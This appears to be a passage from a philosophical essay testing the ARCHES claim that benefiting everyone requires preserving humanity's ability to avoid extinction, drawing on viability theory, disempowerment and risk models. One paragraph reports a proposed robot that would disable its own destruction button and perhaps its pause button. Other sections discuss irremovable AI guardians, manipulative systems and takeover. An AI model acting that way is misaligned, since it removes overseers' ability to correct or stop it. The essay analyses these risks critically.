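Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But they add that the real risk depends on the distribution from which the system is drawn. That distribution depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they leave open how much would be enough.

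The comparison with planets probably overstates the risk. Planets form without regard to human needs, but companies develop AI on a planet where people already live, for customers who want to stay alive. Even a careless company would select to some extent for systems that people can survive.

However, most of that selection happens while people can still correct their mistakes. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compares the conditions for human life to knobs. People don't set them perfectly either, he says, but as long as they control the knobs they can gradually turn them back, as they still could with climate change. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance that some vital condition starts to drift out of range. People survive if they can reverse every drift, but if nobody can reverse any, the chance of getting through 300 years is about 5%. This version of the argument requires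 only that errors keep happening and go uncorrected, not that selection is random, so it fails if the system reliably corrects its own errors.

The evidence from human organisations is mixed. Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that catastrophic failures should be expected in complex systems with tightly connected parts. They also cite research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without an incident, though a prepotent system would have to avoid incidents indefinitely. The Human Fragility Argument is a good reason not to assume that humanity would survive an unstoppable system, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction would be.

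### States from which people can stay alive

Critch compares existential safety to keeping a car on the road, which suggests a more precise definition of the ability to avoid extinction. A car can still be on the road when it is already certain to leave it. If it is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and a sharp bend is ten metres ahead, no steering or braking will keep it on the road.

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, has a concept for this. Let K be the set of states of the world in which humans exist. The viability kernel of K is

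Viab(K) = {x in K : from x, some course of action keeps the world in K for ever}.

Humanity has the ability to avoid extinction, on this reading, when the world is in the kernel. An invented example with four states shows how this differs from being alive:

| State | What people can do next | Are people alive? | Is it in the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence | Stay in 1 or move to 2 | Yes | Yes |
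| 2. Reliance on machines | Return to 1 or move to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Irreversible reliance | Nothing that prevents 4 | Yes | No |
| 4. Extinction | Nothing | No | No |

We find the kernel by starting with the states in which people are alive (1, 2 and 3) and removing every state from which all moves lead outside this set. This removes 3, because it leads to 4 whatever people do. We then repeat the check with the smaller set. States 1 and 2 both remain, because people can stay in 1 and can return to it from 2.

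A system that moves people from state 2 to state 3 takes away their ability to avoid extinction, although nobody dies at that point. A safety test that checked only whether people were alive would miss this loss. Life in state 3 might even be more comfortable than in state 1. To show extinctive AI, the example would need another arrow, straight from state 2 to state 4. People who took that path could have turned back until their final choice.

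If "for ever" is taken literally, the real kernel is empty, because people can't rule out every natural disaster. Critch and Krueger note that nature hasn't caused human extinction in the past 100 centuries, and that a naive statistical estimate of the risk would be at most about 1% per century. If the risk were 1% every century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving natural disasters for a thousand years, but no chance of surviving them for ever. A more practical definition would use the highest probability of survival that people could achieve over a stated period. The ability would then be a matter of degree, and a system would preserve it if it didn't lower that probability by more than an agreed amount.

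The definition also has to specify whose actions count. Suppose Critch's guardian keeps people alive for ever, but they would die if it stopped. If the "course of action" includes the guardian's actions, this state is in the kernel. If people must be able to stay alive whatever the guardian does, the state is outside the kernel. The second reading fits the phrase "humanity's ability" better, because under the first, people could have the ability while depending entirely on a machine they don't control. Whether losing the ability to a reliable guardian would harm anyone is a separate question.

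### Who holds the ability

Even if only human actions count, billions of people may not manage to act together. ARCHES tests whether a system is prepotent by assuming that they all agree. If people couldn't stop a system even then, they couldn't stop it while they disagreed. But in practice, people may be unable to stop a system that they could stop if they all agreed.

Suppose returning from state 2 to state 1 requires ten governments to switch off their machines, and each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do it is about 35%. With fifty governments, it is about 0.5%.

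Real governments influence each other, so they can do better than this. Critch and Krueger point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against CFCs, which governments signed fourteen years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. They also cite a reason for pessimism, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause a sudden collapse in share prices. Fourteen years was short enough to save the ozone layer, but people might have less time to leave state 2.

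Responsibility can also be so widely shared that nobody acts. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch describes a patient who receives a large medical bill because nobody checked the insurance. The patient, the doctor, the administrator and the insurer could each have prevented it, and none of them wanted it. He expects existential risk to arise in the same way. But he also sees an advantage in having many people who can each switch something off. If a disaster destroyed half of humanity, the other half would probably notice and respond.

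Because the test supposes unanimous agreement, it is especially hard to apply to the system that gains power through persuasion. Critch imagines that whenever people try to coordinate against this system, it divides them again with threats and offers. Nobody can stop it if the agreement lasts only a moment, but supposing that the agreement lasts rules out the system's main source of power.

The four-state example depends on the same choice. If the model allows every possible combination of human actions, people in state 2 can return to independence. If it allows only the combinations that existing institutions could bring about, and those institutions can't organise the return, then the kernel contains only state 1. A developer would find it easier to prove that a system preserves the ability in the first sense, but the proof would give people less protection.

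### Losing the ability without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. They start from the premise that economies and states have always needed people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need citizens' taxes, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence keeps societies roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than voting or consumer choice does.

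AI could end the dependence by replacing human labour and thought. The paper compares the result to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture could also stop depending on people. Ideologies that destroyed their followers have tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even without human followers.

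This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on having humans make decisions may lose to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Attempts to solve the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

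Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet their basic needs. People could move from state 2 to state 3 while they are still prosperous.

It is less certain that losing influence would lead to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. This is a loss of influence without extinction. They consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in itself, using the term in its wide sense, but say only that it could plausibly lead to extinction. In a 2024 post that they quote, Critch gives a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity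 will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop what was happening even if they noticed it, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence legislation and public opinion. They also doubt that states, markets and cultures would keep each other in check, since the influence each has on the others can harm people as easily as help them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and attitudes to smoking.

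Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret new technologies, organise for or against them and fight over them, which could slow or reverse the process. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through. He finds the scenario less plausible because it shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

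Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition such as strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, but they argue that AI would weaken all of these. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because people have to resist while they still have leverage. We can't settle this from history, since earlier technologies left economies and armies dependent on people. Jedlička is right that the scenario is not inevitable, but his alternative isn't very reassuring either. He thinks the most serious disruptions could come from how societies react to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

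### Measuring human power

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people still have. Their suggested measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These figures could show that people were becoming more dependent, but not when the dependence would become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such tipping points as an open research question.

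Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the objective of an AI system. Their robot doesn't try to find out what a person wants. For each goal g that she might have, it estimates the probability V(g) that she would achieve it, taking into account her mistakes, other people's behaviour and its own. Her power, measured in bits, is

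W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. If she can reliably choose among eight outcomes, she has 3 bits. The square rewards reliability. With a choice between two certain outcomes she has 1 bit, but with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different results between them, she has 0.

To combine the power of several people, the robot tries to keep the sum of 2^(−W) over all of them as small as possible. Suppose Ines and Jack have 1 bit of power each, which makes the sum ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot took away Ines's last choice, her term would rise to 1, and no gain in Jack's power could bring the sum back down to 1.

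Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door blocked the human's way to her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although it had no information about her goal. They also calculated that in a simple case where a patient human gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot would ask her to confirm twice before obeying. They have not tested the method with real people, and they warn that a robot with an inaccurate world model could overestimate people's power.

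The measure doesn't capture the ability to avoid extinction very well, because the robot calculates each person's power separately. To estimate what Ines can achieve, it averages over the goals that everyone else might have. Shutting down a worldwide network of machines might require billions of people to want the same thing, so the robot estimates that her chance of achieving it is close to zero, as is anyone else's. The robot could therefore make a shutdown impossible while hardly reducing anyone's measured power.

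Extinction would count as a loss of power, because it would end everyone's later choices. But the robot gives less weight to power in the future. In the experiment, each step counted 1% less than the one before, so a loss of power 500 steps away would have less than 1% of the weight of the same loss now. Designers could choose a slower discount, but the robot would still give less weight to a slow, irreversible slide into dependence the further away its consequences were.

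Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot would usually keep its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, since it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it estimated that it greatly increased people's power, it might disable the pause button too. They leave open whether this is undesirable, because the robot would do it only if it increased people's total power. But if the robot were transforming the world and nobody had another way to stop it, disabling the buttons would make it prepotent, even if everyone's measured power went up.

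## Whether benefiting everyone requires that ability

Critch and Krueger give no argument for their claim that a system which benefits all of humanity preserves people's ability to avoid extinction. A natural argument for it starts from the harm of dying early:

1. If humanity goes extinct in the near future, everyone alive at the time dies early.
2. Dying early leaves almost everyone worse off.
3. A system benefits everyone in outcome only if it leaves nobody worse off.
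4. So a system that benefits everyone in outcome does not cause extinction in the near future.

The second step includes the word "almost" because a person in the last days of a painful illness might lose nothing by dying sooner. This exception hardly matters, since the third condition fails if even one person loses. The step also depends on the baseline. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone anyway, a system that killed them an hour earlier would barely make them worse off. Apart from such cases, the argument works.

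But causing extinction is different from taking away the ability to avoid it. Imagine that an AI system makes people rich and irreversibly dependent on machines, and that 200 years later the machines fail and humanity dies out. By then, everyone who was alive when the system started has died of other causes, perhaps after a longer and better life. The system took away humanity's ability to avoid extinction without making any of those people worse off. The people who die in the collapse die early, but most of them would never have been born without the system, which makes it hard to say that the system harmed them overall (the non-identity problem).

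The argument therefore needs another premise, and there are at least three candidates:

- Losing the ability leads to extinction within the lifetimes of people alive now. The Human Fragility Argument gives some support to this for a fast, unstoppable system, but a slow loss of human influence could take much longer to kill anyone.
- Benefiting everyone includes benefiting later generations. This would cover the collapse after 200 years, but the definition of benefit would then have to deal with people whose existence depends on the system.
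- The ability is valuable to people even if they never need it. On the capability approach, someone can lose an option without suffering any other harm. But no individual can prevent human extinction alone, so this premise has to treat a share in a collective power as something that each person has.

None of these is true by definition. Even for benefit in outcome, the claim depends on an assumption about the world or about what is valuable.

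### When everyone expects to gain

If benefit means benefit in expectation, a system can benefit everyone and still risk killing them all. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and an AI system would cause immediate extinction with probability p and otherwise give her 200 years. With the system, her life expectancy is 200(1 − p) years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 80%.

Most people would refuse odds like that, partly because the next 40 years matter more to them than 40 years in the distant future. We can allow for this by assuming that the value of a life grows as the square root of its remaining length. The system then benefits her if (1 − p)√200 > √40, that is, if p is below about 55%.

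To benefit everyone, the system has to be a good bet even for the people with the most to lose:

| Years left without the system | Highest risk worth taking, counting years | Highest risk worth taking, counting square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 78% |
| 40 | 80% | 55% |
| 80 | 60% | 37% |

If nobody has more than 80 years left to live, a system with a one-in-three chance of causing extinction would benefit every living person in expectation on either measure.

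Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI that is far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching the system at once is then better than never launching it whenever

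(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

This limit is sensitive to the assumptions. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about later years. For the same choice between now and never, Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%.

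People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall at a constant rate r while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the risk starts high enough, his formula says to wait until it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

For example, if the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by slightly less than two percentage points, which would not outweigh the deaths during that year. In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours developing it quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

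### Wealth, long life and extinction

The economist Charles Jones reaches very different numbers when the main benefit of AI is wealth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Under these assumptions, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a person's yearly consumption (10%/1%). Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is currently worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption.

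How long it takes for the value of a year of life to rise from six to ten times consumption depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility it loses value slowly, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. Economists often assume a faster decline, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 or more. At 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five times consumption. It is already worth six, so they should not use the AI at all.

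In a second model, all the risk comes at the moment of launch. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different benefits:

| What AI brings if people survive | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

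Even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk, because with this much risk aversion, consumption can only improve a year of life up to a limit. A longer life can justify more, because it adds years, which are also what extinction takes away. Bostrom's limits are so high mainly because he assumes an enormous gain in longevity.

Nobody knows the right inputs for these models, and Jones describes his yearly risks as made up. But one plausible case in which the acceptable risk is above zero is enough to show that benefit in expectation is compatible with a risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So if "benefits everyone" means that everyone gains in expectation, the claim in ARCHES is false as a strict implication, and slightly changing its wording won't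 make it true.

Requiring everyone to gain does make a difference, though. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. In Jones's models, people with low incomes should accept more risk for a higher standard of living. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off may therefore launch sooner, while one who needs every person to gain can accept no more risk than the person with the lowest limit, who is probably young, healthy and rich.

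### Objections to the gamble

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Counting future generations usually makes extinction much worse, because extinction prevents all later lives. In Jones's second model, if AI doesn't change death rates, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less.

But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future can have the opposite effect. Jones finds that with very little discounting, even a 90% risk is worth taking. This is partly because the birth rate stays fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. He gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%, because every later generation would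 live twice as long.

This reasoning assumes that humanity can get the longer lives only by taking the gamble. If medicine could achieve the same gain a century later without the risk, gambling now would bring forward a benefit that nearly all future people would have had anyway. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticised Bostrom for treating medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue.

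In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. On a preference account of benefit, these wishes count even if we consider only existing people. Let the person with 40 years left value humanity's survival after her death as much as L more years of her own life. If humanity would survive without the AI system, she gains in expectation only if

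p < 160 / (200 + L).

With L = 0, the limit is 80%, as before. It falls to 40% with L = 200 and to about 13% with L = 1,000. Concern for the future can make the acceptable risk small, but not zero unless she gives human survival absolute priority over her own life.

Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting perspective is correct all things considered, and that he was studying one part of a more complicated moral view. He also doubted that governments give much weight to people in the distant future. Other participants disagreed about how much ordinary people care. One pointed to falling birth rates, and another to rules for nuclear waste meant to protect people for hundreds of years. Neither establishes what value of L to use, since people can, for example, want few children and still be horrified by the prospect of extinction.

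Kulveit also criticised the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas in Bostrom's analysis a planner decides for everyone. This difference is a good reason to think launching the system could be wrong, but it does not show that people fail to benefit in expectation, since someone can do a person good without asking her.

Another participant pointed out that death may not be the worst outcome. If powerful people controlled the AI, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. An outcome that people consider worse than death would count as a negative number in the calculation, so even a small chance of it could greatly lower the acceptable risk of extinction.

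Jones identifies the limitation of his models that matters most for ARCHES. In them, a 10% chance of human extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Bostrom likewise says in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. But if exactly 10% of people die, the other 90% can still prevent extinction. Any definition of benefit based only on individuals' own expected years of life must rank the two cases equally, although only the first can end humanity's ability to save itself.

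### A guardian that people cannot dismiss

A system could also take over the job of preventing human extinction and leave humanity unable to do it. Suppose humanity, left alone, has a 10% chance of going extinct each century. A guardian like the one Critch imagined takes over all decisions about weapons, diseases and other AI systems, and cuts the risk to 0.1% a century. The chance of surviving for a thousand years rises from about 35% to about 99%. People live well, but they can't overrule the guardian or switch it off.

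If humanity's ability has to hold whatever the guardian does, people have lost it. As long as nobody is worse off, the guardian is then a counterexample to the claim that benefiting everyone requires that ability, even for benefit in outcome.

Some people would certainly feel worse off under the guardian because they would no longer control their own future. But few airline passengers consider it a loss that they cannot fly the plane, although the comparison is imperfect because passengers choose to board and the authorities can ground an airline. The objection also relies on a very strict standard. Somebody would surely prefer more danger and more control, and if one such person could rule out the guardian, hardly any system would count as benefiting everyone.

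A better reply is that nobody could be confident enough that the guardian was safe. Critch and Krueger say that trying to build a safe prepotent system would seem an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, and ask why people shouldn't instead build highly beneficial systems that are not prepotent. They also distinguish control from ordinary instruction. Control, such as unplugging a system, lets people keep or regain command of a situation when they can't understand the system or direct it in the usual way. People would have no such last resort against a guardian they couldn't dismiss.

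If the guardian might be unsafe, launching it could improve humanity's long-term chance of survival while putting the generation that launches it at greater risk. If there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw and causes extinction at once, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is about 94%, compared with 35% without it. The risk of extinction over the next fifty years, though, is about 5% either way. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is still about 79%, but people alive today face roughly four times the risk they would face without the guardian.

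It is also unclear why the guardian would have to be permanent. If people could dismiss it, they would keep their ability and have the same protection until they dismissed it. Making it permanent helps only if people would otherwise dismiss it by mistake, or if some group would disable it to seize power. But nobody could then correct the guardian's mistakes, so the choice depends on whether people or the guardian would make the worse errors. According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a critical essay from AI Frontiers, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are likelier than people to answer important moral questions correctly. The essay objects that nobody could guarantee such a handover would not eventually lead to extinction.

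A reliable guardian would be a counterexample to the claim as Critch and Krueger word it, at least if "humanity's ability" means an ability that people have themselves. It would still be consistent with a similar claim, that a system which benefits everyone does not make human survival less secure.

### Extinction by choice

If everyone freely stopped having children, humanity would die out in about 120 years. This extinction would be compatible with Critch and Krueger's claim, as long as no AI system took away people's chance to change their minds.

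The case is harder if people ask for something irreversible. If everyone asks an AI system to make them permanently infertile and it does, it has benefited all of them, judged by what they want at the time, but it has also removed their ability to avoid extinction. If some of them later regret it, whether it benefited them depends on whether their earlier or later preferences count. If nobody ever regrets it, the case is a counterexample to the claim that benefiting everyone requires preserving that ability.

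But it requires everyone to agree. Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that humanity could die out even if some people kept having children, because too small a population lacks genetic diversity. Estimates of the minimum size range from 150 to 40,000 people. If one person in a million wanted humanity to continue, that would be 8,000 people. A system that made everyone infertile would override their wishes, so it would not benefit everyone.

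The way people reach their decision matters too. Torres imagines a superintelligence that is extremely good at social manipulation and convinces everyone that having children is wrong. If it used good arguments and no coercion, some philosophers would see nothing bad in the result. But a system that can persuade everybody of this could perhaps persuade them of anything, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the decision is good for them. A proof of benefit that relied on their consent would have to show that the system hadn't obtained that consent by manipulation.

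Even a free decision could be hard on the last generation. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if people stopped having children, accepts that the last people's lives could be miserable enough to justify creating a few more, so that humanity dies out in phases. Another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, argues that many people would become despondent if they knew extinction was near, and would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. Capable machines might meet the last people's physical needs, but that would not necessarily prevent these psychological harms.

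### Whether being extinct is bad

Some objections to the claim come from views on which extinction is no loss, or is even an improvement. Torres classifies these views by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everybody agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. They disagree about the state that follows:

| View | Being extinct | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone |
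|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Neither good nor bad in itself | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths |
| Further-loss | Bad, because of what no longer exists | Bad, and on some versions extremely bad | Very bad, both for the deaths and for what is lost |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than continuing to exist | Good, or at least an improvement | Very bad for most who hold this view, though they prefer the state that follows |

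Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now.

Equivalence views do not affect the four-step argument, which relies only on the harm of early death, but they matter for the extra premise about later generations. Someone with an equivalence view can condemn a system that leads to a violent collapse in 200 years because of what the victims go through, but she does not object to the absence of everyone who would have lived after them. If humanity lost its ability and then died out by free choice and without suffering, she would see no harm.

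Further-loss views are more diverse. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because it would prevent so much happiness. Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), defends survival without trying to maximise the number of happy lives. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that wanting it to continue is the right response to that value.

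Frick's argument gives people a reason to protect humanity's future, but it does not show that losing this future harms any particular person. A system could therefore benefit everyone and still destroy something valuable. Scheffler's view comes closer to supporting the claim. He argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and that extinction would end music, friendship, jokes and nearly everything else people value. If so, a system that makes extinction unavoidable acts against the wishes of people alive today, even if they all die of old age first. On a preference account of benefit, that makes them worse off. This argument applies only to people who care about the future in this way.

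Benatar, by contrast, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On this view, every birth is a harm, and an empty world is better than a populated one. But he rejects killing people or forcing them to stop reproducing, so he would condemn most ways in which an AI system could take away humanity's ability to survive.

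Benatar's view could still imply that a system would do good by gently persuading people to die out. But Critch and Krueger limit their claim to "broadly agreeable" definitions of benefit, and few people would agree to a definition on which it is always worse to be born. This limit answers the objection without showing that Benatar is wrong.

### Replacement by AI

Other thinkers would accept human extinction because something better could replace humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if humans could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should arrange their own extinction so that these beings could have the Earth's resources.

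AI Frontiers calls the belief that AI should replace people "successionism" and describes two forms. The first is utilitarian. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people from the same resources, total wellbeing would be highest if AI had nearly all the resources. The second is based on valuing intelligence or evolutionary fitness. The essay quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said that "we should not resist succession" to AI. It also cites Critch's estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter. These are one researcher's estimates, so they show at most that the view has some supporters.

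Successionists mostly argue that replacing humanity with AI would make the universe better, not that it would benefit humanity. The gains would go to AI systems, and if those systems killed people to make room for themselves, every person who wanted to live would lose. The utilitarian version is therefore an objection to the goal of benefiting humanity, not an example of a system that benefits every person while destroying their ability to survive.

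Peaceful replacement comes closer to being a counterexample. In this scenario, people live out long and happy lives while AI systems gradually inherit the Earth. If people chose this freely and could reverse it, they would keep the ability until the end. If they couldn't reverse it, whether it is a counterexample again depends on whether living people lose anything when humanity has no future.

Sometimes the disagreement is only about words. Torres notes that some writers use "humanity" to include descendants of other species, or even machines, if they have a comparable moral status. Under that definition, replacement by such successors would not count as extinction. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained. A broader definition doesn't help anyone who dies in the replacement, though.

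There may also be little reason to choose between people and AI systems. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise in which AI systems receive 99.99% of resources and people receive 0.01%. If AI could use the resources of other planets and stars, that small share might still make every person richer than today. But according to the same essay, nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and a utilitarian who had to choose would probably choose the AI systems. People therefore have a reason to keep their ability to avoid extinction while they negotiate any such arrangement.

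### Why the requirement is nearly necessary

Critch and Krueger were right to hedge with "by most definitions". A defensible version of their claim is that preserving humanity's ability to avoid extinction is nearly necessary for benefiting everyone, if benefit is judged by outcomes and includes people's interest in what happens after they die. This version covers the most likely ways of losing that ability, in which a system kills people or leaves them unable to correct its mistakes, and allows for rare exceptions such as a perfectly reliable guardian.

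If the ability were strictly necessary, a critic could reject any system that removed it. Since it is only nearly necessary, developers can reply that their system is an exception, but they then have to prove that too. If the system is a guardian, they would need to show that it will stay reliable for as long as people depend on it. If it makes an irreversible change that people have asked for, they would need to show that everyone wants the change and that nobody has been manipulated into wanting it.

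When benefit is measured in expectation, the exceptions are not rare, because any sufficiently large benefit can outweigh some risk of extinction. The simplest remedy is to require both that each person gain in expectation and that the chance of losing the ability stay below a fixed limit. Someone would have to choose the limit, and much could depend on that choice. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, everyone would gain in expectation from a system that raised growth to 10% a year and carried a 4% risk of extinction, but a limit of 1% would exclude it.

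## Why extinction is easier to agree on than benefit

Preserving humanity's ability to avoid extinction could still be a better research goal than benefiting everyone, if people find it easier to agree on. Critch and Krueger rely on this idea in ARCHES. They chose to study extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is more concrete and people broadly agree that the survival of the species matters.

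People can agree on the goal of avoiding extinction more easily than on which scenarios count as extinction. They can want to avoid it without settling every borderline case, just as they can want to reduce poverty without agreeing on a poverty line.

A proof needs agreement on the scenarios too. The viability kernel depends on K, the set of states in which humans exist, so someone must decide which states belong to K. Suppose two people agree that a lifeless Earth is outside K but disagree about a world inhabited only by digital copies of human minds. They could avoid every state that either counts as extinction, but this might rule out a future that one of them wants. If they avoid only the states that both count as extinction, the proof will allow an outcome that one of them regards as everyone's death.

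### Agreeing for different reasons

In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. One judge might order a factory to stop polluting a river because the pollution violates the neighbours' property rights, and another because the damage costs more than the factory earns. Sunstein also described the reverse, where people writing a constitution may agree on an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires in particular cases.

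People with different theories of benefit can agree that killing everyone would be bad. A hedonist objects to the lost pleasure, someone who defines benefit as satisfying preferences objects that people want to live, and someone who values capabilities objects that the dead have no options. Nearly anyone can also endorse the phrase "benefiting humanity", much as they can endorse equality in a constitution, but people start to disagree when they have to apply it to a particular case, such as an assistant that helped a writer finish her book but left her miserable.

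The philosopher Bernard Gert argued that people agree more readily about evils than about goods because all rational people want to avoid death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure unless they have an adequate reason to accept them. People may rank these harms differently, as when one patient accepts years of pain to live longer and another doesn't. But the ranking hardly matters if a disaster kills everyone and benefits no one.

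Gert also pointed out that a person can always refrain from killing anyone, but nobody can promote everyone's good all the time. Helping requires choosing whom to help. The same is true of a machine, which could leave eight billion people alive without setting priorities among them, but would have to set priorities to divide its help among them.

The harms on his list apply more to killing than to extinction itself, because a freely chosen and comfortable end to humanity would involve few or none of them.

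### A policy that every rule rejects

In the example with Ines, Jack and Kofi, different rules for combining their interests selected different policies. Now add a policy D that costs each of them 100:

| Rule | Best of the original policies | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | A, with 19 | −300 |
| Best result for the worst-off person | B, with 2 | −100 |
| Largest product of gains | C, with 9 | None, because everyone loses |
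| Nobody may lose | B and C both pass | Fails |

Rules that use only rankings also reject D. All three people put it last, so it gets no points in a Borda count and loses every vote by three to none. One of Arrow's conditions, that the social ranking must follow a unanimous preference, alone puts D last. The choice of Harsanyi's weights doesn't matter either, because D scores −100 under any non-negative weights that add up to 1. Multiplying all of Kofi's numbers by 100 earlier changed the machine's choice from A to B, but it still leaves D last with −10,200.

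Designers can therefore exclude D without comparing the strength of different people's preferences or choosing a voting rule. That is an advantage for a goal as contested as benefiting everyone. But excluding D does not help them choose among A, B and C.

The argument also needs everyone to rank D low. Suppose Kofi is one of the few people who would welcome extinction and values D at +5. In the original units, the rules in the table still reject D, and it loses to any other policy by two votes to one. But the result now depends on the scale. If someone multiplies Kofi's numbers by 100, D totals +300 and B totals 204, so a machine that maximises the total will choose D. A weighted sum also chooses D if Kofi's weight is above about 97%.

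One dissenter doesn't make D a reasonable choice, but his dissent means that designers have to defend the rule they use to reject it. Some philosophers and AI researchers do favour extinction or replacement, so designers can't rely on strict unanimity in practice. The asymmetry is still there as a matter of degree, because many more rules reject D than select any one of the other policies.

### What ethics guidelines agree on

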